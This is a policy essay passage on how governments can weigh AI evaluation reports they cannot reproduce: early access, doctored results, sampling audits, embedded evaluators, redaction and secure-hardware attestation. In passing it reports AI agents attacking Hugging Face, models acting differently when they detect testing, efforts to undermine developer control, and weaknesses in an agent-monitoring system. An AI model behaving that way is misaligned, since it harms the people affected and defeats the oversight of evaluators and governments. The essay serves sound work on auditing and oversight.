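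On 24 September Politico gave a fuller explanation, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) sets out the evidence, most of it from anonymous sources. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions.

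Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. AISI's director also acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. These public statements establish that AISI was left out, but the evidence for the White House's request comes only from the two unnamed officials.

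The senior official also told Politico that having the US test first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits this policy if US agencies had already finished testing it. Alternatively, officials may have applied the policy unevenly, or one of them may have described a new practice as an old one. People outside the process can't tell which explanation is right without the framework document.

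On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan, the British minister, confirmed on the record that AISI would keep its early access and that the UK had worked closely with the United States to secure it. When Bloomberg asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

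OpenAI at least has continued to cooperate, and AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

### The security argument and its critics

The American case starts from the fact that whoever gets a strong hacking model first can use it to repair weaknesses in software or to exploit them. If US agencies have it a few weeks before anyone else, they can repair government systems and help others repair theirs. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Foreign users also benefit when the repair is a patch to software they run.

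Early access also carries risks. Each additional organisation that can use a model before release adds to the risk that someone will steal the model or leak the findings, and AISI often tests models with their safeguards off. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos Preview was too risky to sell, so the government was not alone in seeing a danger. The restrictions in the executive order are fairly modest on paper. Companies take part voluntarily, the head start is at most 30 days, and the order rules out a compulsory licence for new models.

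Some analysts think the United States also has political reasons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Chatham House argued against the restrictions in July, saying that holding back valuable technology does not fully prevent its spread and that a restriction just before release does not slow development. It said that shutting out allies and their safety institutes would leave governments with less evidence and less practice in working together, and would not make the United States any readier for a shared emergency, such as a global financial crash caused by AI. It also objected that American policy is unpredictable, since allies cannot plan around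 access that disappears and returns within three weeks.

The point about spread is weaker than the others. A restriction that eventually fails may still allow a month for repairs, which may be all that US agencies want. Chatham House's point about evidence is stronger. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, and called its exclusion a "worrying precedent". If he is right about AISI's capacity, denying it access to a model could mean that the US government, as well as the UK's, misses dangerous flaws.

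Most of the security reasons apply much less to test results than to the model itself. An outsider with access to Mythos 5.1 could use it to attack a bank, whereas one with a summary like the one AISI published in April could learn roughly how dangerous the model is, but not how to carry out an attack. Detailed transcripts are riskier because they may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. The United States could have kept Mythos 5.1 within its borders for a month and still told its allies, in general terms, what the model could do.

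CAISI's silence is harder to justify than a delay in sharing a model. A delay to allow repairs ends when the repairs are finished, but CAISI was still not publishing in November, five months after the reported instruction. There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests themselves secret, since developers could train models to pass them and an adversary could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But that argument does not explain why CAISI would stop publishing warnings about Chinese models that anyone can already download.

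### Permission at first and second hand

In September, AISI could not get Mythos 5.1, even though it had the money, the specialists and the record of testing models for the companies that built them that Europe seemed to lack in April. Britain is one of the closest allies of the United States, but according to the reports, a request from one White House office was enough to block AISI's access. No law had changed, and the US government apparently did not have to issue an order.

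A law might have strengthened AISI's position. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. This could work for a product such as Fable 5.1, because a developer that refused would lose British customers. It would probably not have worked for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations, so Britain would have had no sales to ban. The EU's rules have much the same weakness.

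Governments that rely on AISI's published reports depend on the same permission but have less influence over it. Narayan could lobby Washington and meet the heads of the companies, while a minister in Ghana or Peru had no part in those talks and might not have known that a report was missing. AISI also serves British priorities first. When Narayan confirmed its access in a speech, he said he wanted to make Britain "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack" with AI. AISI chooses which results to publish and has no obligation to other governments.

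The test-ban network offers more protection against this kind of refusal, because a station in a neighbouring country can record what a state withholds. Closed AI models have no equivalent, although outsiders can test the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, once it goes on general sale. Mythos 5.1 was never released to the public, so a government outside the approved group could learn only what Anthropic and its partners chose to share.

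## Why should a government believe results it cannot reproduce?

A government that receives a test result still has to decide how far to believe it. Suppose the health ministry in the earlier example gets a reassuring report from the company whose model it wants to buy for its hospitals. The company wants the sale, and the ministry can't repeat the tests. The ministry can still work out how much to trust a favourable report from that company, and what would justify trusting it more.

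### How a report can mislead

A sender can publish selectively without stating anything false. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It gave a private version of the report to METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A government with only the public version would have assumed that the speedup was further below two.

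Testers can guard against selective publication by listing every planned test in advance and accounting for each one afterwards, including any they abandoned. An outside evaluator who sees both the private and public versions can also report the difference, as METR did.

Testers may also miss an ability because they don't try hard enough to draw it out, which the field calls weak elicitation. A model given one attempt and no tools may fail to break into a network that it would have entered on the tenth attempt with a better prompt. In 2025, METR complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and it expected more elicitation to raise the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

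More time and deeper access are the main remedies. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can help testers tell a refusal from an inability. A report should also give the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, so that readers can judge the effort. A government could test the evaluator by secretly including a model known to have the ability, much as the OPCW hides a chemical in a control sample.

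The tested version may differ from the one the company releases. Developers keep training a model until shortly before launch, and a test on an early version can miss abilities that appear later. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. Testing the final candidate removes most of this risk. The evaluator can reduce it further by naming the exact version tested and repeating a few tests on the public model after release. Attestation could eventually tie a result to a particular model.

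Testing only the final version of a model can miss problems that arise earlier. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A ministry buying a product mainly needs results on the released version, but a government worried about accidents inside AI companies also needs results from earlier stages.

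Records can be wrong because of fraud or carelessness. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. This may well have been a slip, but readers of the public report could not have noticed it. Someone outside the company can guard against such errors by comparing the report with the underlying records.

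A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so evaluators try to make their tests realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use.

Each of these remedies leaves the other faults in place. Perfectly kept records of a feeble test are still records of a feeble test.

### What one favourable report is worth

The effect of a dishonest sender is easier to see with numbers. Before reading anything, the ministry puts the chance that the model has some dangerous capability at 20%. The evaluator's test is good but imperfect. It finds nothing in 10% of the models that have the capability and in 95% of those that don't. (These figures are invented.)

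Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. An honest evaluator reports "none found" for 20 of the dangerous models and 760 of the safe ones. The ministry has one of these 780 favourable reports, so the chance that its model is dangerous is 20 in 780, or about 2.6%.

Now suppose the sender reports half of its unfavourable results as favourable. The test catches 180 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 40 safe ones, but the sender reports 90 of those dangerous models and 20 of those safe ones as favourable. The favourable reports then cover 110 dangerous models and 780 safe ones, so the chance that a model with a favourable report is dangerous is 110 in 890, or about 12%.

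A second evaluator, honest and independent of the first, tests the same model and also finds nothing. It would have passed 11 of those 110 dangerous models and 741 of the 780 safe ones, so the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 11 in 752, or about 1.5%.

| What the ministry has received | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No report | 20% |
| A favourable report from an honest sender | 2.6% |
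| A favourable report from a sender that hides half its bad results | 12% |
| That doctored report and a favourable one from an honest, independent evaluator | 1.5% |
| Two favourable reports from honest, independent evaluators | 0.3% |
| Two favourable reports from honest evaluators that miss exactly the same models | 2.6% |

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a model is dangerous after a favourable report. If p is the chance before the report, m the share of dangerous models that get a favourable report and c the share of safe models that get one, the new chance is pm / (pm + (1 − p)c).

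If the ministry refuses any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, it should buy if the report is honest and decline if it is doctored, even though the two reports may be identical. A favourable report from a sender who hides results is only as informative as an honest report from a test that misses 54% of dangerous models. Finding out whether the sender hides results can therefore matter as much as improving the test.

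By contrast, a ministry can take a company's admission of a dangerous capability almost at face value. An unfavourable report raises the chance that the model has the capability to about 82%, whether the company is honest or hides half its bad results, because hiding makes such reports rarer but no less accurate.

In practice, nobody will tell the ministry what share of bad results the sender hides, but it can try several values and see whether its decision changes. If the sender hides all of them, a favourable report provides no evidence, so the chance stays at 20%.

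### When two evaluators count as one

The second report helped so much because the two evaluators' mistakes were independent. But evaluators often share methods or access. If both use the same tasks on the same version of the model, with the same safeguards active and the same few days for testing, they will tend to miss the same dangerous models. At worst, the second evaluator misses all 20 of the dangerous models that the first missed, and the chance that a model cleared by both is dangerous stays at 2.6%. That is about nine times the 0.3% a ministry would calculate if it assumed the reports were independent. If the second evaluator misses half of those 20 models, the chance is about 1.4%.

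Two evaluators that depend on the same developer for income have the same reason to soften a bad result, even if their methods are entirely different. Depending on developers for access can create the same incentive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for a major assessment in the autumn of 2026, but acknowledged that criticising the company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

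An evaluator's personal ties to AI companies also affect how far a government should trust its results. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant in this position would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

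METR's published record makes it hard to dismiss as biased towards the company. In the review where it found the miscounted answer, METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, though METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence. A government counting reports should still take Gyges's point seriously. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any favourable reports it writes on the two companies could miss the same problems.

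AISI, which British taxpayers fund, provides a useful second opinion. But like METR, it needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release, so a developer that wanted to hide something could limit both in the same way.

### Checking records at random

A government with access to the raw records can check some of them. Nuclear inspectors do something similar in a store with thousands of containers. They cannot measure every one, so they use a formula to decide how many to choose at random.

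Let N be the number of records, d the number that someone has altered, and b the chance the government will accept of missing every altered record. A random sample of n records leaves out any particular record with a chance of 1 − n/N. It therefore leaves out all d altered records with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If 100 of 10,000 test records have been altered, checking about 295 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. The size of the archive makes little difference if the altered share stays the same. With 1,000 altered records out of 100,000, the same chance requires about 300 checks.

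Rare alterations are much harder to catch. If ten of the 10,000 records are altered, the government needs about 2,600 checks, and if one is altered, it needs 9,500. A sender may need to alter only one record, such as the single transcript in which the model succeeded. It would make sense to check every record that the main conclusion depends on and to sample the rest.

The formula assumes that the checker recognises every altered record it examines, but a well-forged transcript looks genuine. The government has to compare it with something the sender could not also have changed, such as another organisation's log, or have someone rerun the test. If the checker recognises only half of the altered records in the sample, it needs about 590 checks instead of 295. The sender must also hand over or lock the whole set before the government picks the sample. Otherwise, the sender could correct any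 altered records in the sample before handing them over.

A sample of transcripts gives no information about abilities that nobody tested. Ten thousand genuine transcripts of hacking tests, for example, don't show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A sample also won't expose a poor choice of prompts, or the use of the wrong version of the model if the records consistently give the wrong name. Sampling also misses deleted runs unless there is a separate record to compare with, such as how much computing the tests used.

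Bot Mutiny reports that METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic was meant to examine how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The public knows about it only because METR disclosed it.

### Standards for reports and audits

If every evaluator had to disclose such things, governments would not have to rely on each one's candour. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is one attempt at a common rule. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are evaluating. It also requires them to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find, according to the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit research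 lab that evaluates AI systems.

Other evaluators could copy a simple practice from METR, whose recent reports open by stating whether the company could remove material, whether it did, and whether any findings depended heavily on what it removed. An official with no technical training can read this in a minute and learn a good deal about how far to trust the rest of the report.

Financial auditors also state a level of assurance, which tells readers how thoroughly they checked. Limited assurance means the auditor found nothing to suggest that a statement is wrong. Reasonable assurance takes much more work and lets the auditor say that the statement is right in all important respects. A reader who mistakes the first for the second will think the audit was more thorough than it was. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four similar levels for audits of AI companies, ranging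 from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to withstand deliberate deception. Verifying that a state is complying with an AI treaty would require a level near the top of that range, because the state might be trying to deceive the inspectors.

Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access, which describe what an evaluator receives:

- At the lowest level, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, and they get minimal information about it. Charnock and colleagues consider this suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.
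- At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and they get substantial information. This suits a large jump in ability.
- At the highest level, they can examine the model fully and train it further, with comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it. This suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

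Assurance depends on more than access, because an evaluator with full access for one afternoon could vouch for very little. But a government can use the level of access to adjust its estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous. If a test at the lowest level of access missed 40% of dangerous models instead of 10%, an honest favourable report would lower the ministry's estimate from 20% to only about 10%.

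### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, independent evaluators mostly tested models before release and worked from outside the companies that made them. After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October 2026. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it would show this material to evaluators, who would publish evidence and conclusions.

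Six METR staff have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic's loss of its veto was a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic did not block it or remove anything, but readers could know this only because the review was published. If Anthropic had used its veto, a foreign government might never have learned that the review existed.

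The power to redact mattered a great deal. On 5 November METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate.

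METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, since the missing evidence included estimates of progress in Anthropic's methods. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe. A government in Nairobi or Lima therefore knows METR's main conclusions and roughly what is missing, but it cannot tell whether another analyst with the same evidence would have reached METR's figure of 1.3.

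METR disagreed with its host, Anthropic, despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such disagreement is useful to outside governments because a company that controlled the conclusions would probably have left it out.

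Not every inside assessment loses its evidence to redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. The report covered the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, while the autumn assessment covered the speed of research, which competitors would pay to know about. Governments should probably expect the heaviest redactions when the evidence on a safety question is also commercially valuable.

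*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, while accepting that some redaction was unavoidable. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. METR's own report, six weeks later, fell well short of this ideal for reasons METR did not control.

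### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes as essential Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what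 employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce may ask for more access during the assessment, and it will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions.

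Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters more than the redactions, because a company's most capable models may be ones it has not released. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found something alarming in an internal model, the committee would learn of it, but other governments would have no right to be told.

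METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. A government should still give Goodfire's findings less weight as an outside check than Apollo's or METR's, because the main purpose of Goodfire's work is to help OpenAI.

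OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, where they might see problems that staff had not thought to mention. She added that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance.

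These are first attempts, and the evaluators have been open about their limits. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months, and these attempts fall short of that. A six-week visit can't establish what happens after it ends. All of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and none gives a foreign government the unredacted findings.

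### Whether companies act on the findings

Governments might worry less about missing evidence if companies reliably fixed whatever evaluators found. The best evidence on whether companies do this is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published through Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own published frameworks.

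Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

This definition is strict, so the 86% can overstate the share of findings that companies ignored. A company that retrained a model because of an evaluator's report but never mentioned it would count as not having responded. Some companies surely do this, since announcing the fix would draw attention to the flaw. But an unannounced fix does little to help a ministry decide whether its hospitals are using the fixed version.

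Governments did not do much with the findings either. The study found that 40 of the 211 had some use in policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, like those for food, drugs and transport. GovAI's paper and the one by Charnock and colleagues also urge stronger outside scrutiny, but Casper helped write all three, so a ministry should not count them as independent opinions.

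Some cases are more encouraging. After criticising the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting the live system, but that METR has not verified this.

A ministry that reads about a serious flaw in a model it uses should not assume that the company has fixed it. It can ask the company which version contains the fix, and ask the evaluator whether anyone has tested that version. If nobody has, the earlier unfavourable report is still better evidence than the company's unverified claim.

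## What has to stay secret, and can a result be proved without revealing it?

To check an AI test result thoroughly, a government would need to see the questions, the transcripts and perhaps the model itself. Some of this material could do real damage if it leaked. The type of material determines both who a leak would harm and how much an institute or company can safely share. Where they can't share it, secure hardware or cryptography may still be able to prove what score the test produced.

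### Who a leak would harm

Revealing details that help attackers would harm the public. A transcript of a model breaking into a hospital network is partly instructions for repeating the attack. An institute therefore cannot send such raw records to many governments, and it may need to omit some passages from the full report. A verdict or a summary contains no such instructions, so it is much safer to share. A government can also request a test of its own hospital network if the details go only to the network's operators. Cyber findings usually become less dangerous once everyone has installed a patch, so the institute could release the transcripts later. Dangerous biological findings generally have no equivalent of a patch and may have to stay secret for decades.

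Leaked test questions would harm everyone who relies on the test, because a developer could train its model to pass. This could happen by accident if the questions end up on websites the developer uses as training data. The institute therefore can't release the transcripts widely, since they contain the questions, or print the whole test in its full report. It can still publish the marking rules, a few sample questions and any questions it no longer uses, and it can run the test for another government on request. A government that writes its own questions, say in Kiswahili, also risks exposing them, because it normally has to send them to the developer's servers to get answers.

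Trade secrets matter mainly to the company, though the public would also be harmed if criminals stole the parameters of a dangerous model. None of the five levels of access requires handing over the parameters, because the developer can run a requested test on its own computers. A full report may have to leave out training methods or measurements of research speed, as METR's autumn report on Anthropic did. Raw records are riskier to share because a competitor can use a model's answers to train a new model, which is called distillation. But distillation normally takes a very large number of answers, so it is a weak reason to refuse a government a few hundred transcripts.

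Classified methods and findings are the most restrictive category. A state can withhold even the verdict, on the grounds that rivals who knew what a model can do would know what to look for. It can still issue advice and secretly give close allies more detail. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the US National Security Agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The US administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, according to a summary of VandeHei's story in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). A foreign government might never learn what was wrong with them.

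### Different versions for different readers

An institute can deal with much of this by preparing several versions of a result. It could publish a summary, send a full report to governments in confidence, and give the details of a weakness only to those who can fix it. Officials who need the transcripts could read them on a system that prevents copying.

A confidential report is more likely to leak as more governments receive it. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year among n recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten governments and 85% for 187, the number that have signed the test-ban treaty. The CTBTO can send its recordings to every member partly because a recording of a distant tremor doesn't help anyone build a bomb. An AI institute could share most of its summaries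 that widely, but not its most dangerous transcripts.

The most systematic guide to these risks is Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from RUSI, a London defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate what could go wrong when a developer gives an outside evaluator each kind of access. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. Some of their ratings are:

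| What the outsider receives | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |
| Answers to questions put to the model | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| A view of the model's internal workings | High | Medium | Medium | High |
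| The power to change its internal workings | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that evaluation data and results, along with the model's answers, are among the least risky things to share, which is encouraging for governments that will never have access to the model itself. The main danger is a mistake, such as an official leaving a report in an unprotected folder. Approved recipients can lose control of what they receive. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

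The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google supported the project, and a developer has an interest in exaggerating the risks of access, which makes the low overall rating for results more believable. But the ratings assume a private evaluator working on a closed model and don't cover government regulators. The list of likely thieves includes state-sponsored groups, so a developer may fear that the government asking for its test records is itself an adversary.

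Many of the recommended precautions are ordinary computer security. Accounts should expire automatically, staff should see only what they need, and anyone who discovers a leak should have to report it quickly. A small ministry could manage most of these, and an institute could require them before sending the ministry the full report.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure while their researchers were testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

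The public had heard about the findings three days earlier, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses.

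Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Some companies also knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of the world's online traffic.

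Governments outside this circle may also have received private briefings. If they had only the public statements, they had little more than a verdict and some advice. The advice was useful, because a finance ministry can start replacing the cryptography in its payment system without knowing how the attack works, but the ministry would have more trouble deciding how urgent the work was. The NSA wanted its operators to speed up immediately, while Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030. Constantin's article reports that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. This doesn't mean there was an immediate threat, but it suggests less time than many officials might have assumed.

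*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should hold back discoveries that threaten systems in use while others work out the consequences and prepare repairs, but argues that the research itself should continue at full speed. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, and no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their own statement.

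States without frontier developers have good reason to support both parts of this argument. Many of them will be slow to replace their cryptography, so publishing the attack now could hurt them most. But if others are likely to rediscover it, secrecy only gives these states time to prepare, and they need to know roughly how much. One clue is that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new methods, now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. A ministry that can't see the findings could reasonably treat that date as a better guide to the urgency than the official reassurances.

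### When secrecy protects a reputation

A company can call a finding dangerous when it is mainly embarrassing, and a government can classify evidence that it bought an insecure system. Outsiders who see only a blacked-out page can't tell whether the secrecy protects security or reputation. Hurel and colleagues list both security and reputational risks among those that shared rules on access should help manage. A developer negotiating such rules could easily cite security to justify restrictions that protect its reputation.

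Defenders of secrecy can reply that a finding is often both embarrassing and dangerous. Publishing a phrase that an evaluator found switches off a model's safeguards, for example, would embarrass the company but also help criminals. This is a good reason to withhold the phrase, but not the fact that the safeguards failed. The company could report that the safeguards failed in 30 of 100 attempts without revealing the prompts.

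A fair rule would therefore depend on what the removed passage contains, whatever the company's motive. For each removal, the report could state what kind of secret the removal protects and when someone will review it. An outside evaluator who had seen the passage could confirm the description. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI already partly follow this rule, since OpenAI can't demand a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Classified findings are harder to handle, because a foreign government has no reason to expect that anyone it trusts will see them.

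### Running a test inside secure hardware

Sometimes the developer won't hand over the model, and the evaluator also doesn't want the developer to see the test questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for a developer and an evaluator to run a test together without trusting each other. The aim is similar to that of the warhead information barriers, which reveal a result but not the measurement behind it.

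Their method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a computer. The processor encrypts the memory there, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The hardware also signs statements with a secret key stored in it, which nobody should be able to extract.

The other ingredient is a hash, a short code calculated from a file that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A test then works as follows:

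1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The protected area starts up with software that anyone can inspect, and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check that statement. The developer then encrypts and uploads the model, and the evaluator does the same with the test program and questions.
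4. The protected area decrypts everything, runs the test and calculates one overall score.
5. The hardware signs an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. The attestation goes into a public log.

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of this technology. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the limited memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They also ran the same tests without the protection, on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip, the type that normally runs AI models.

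| | Protected area | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

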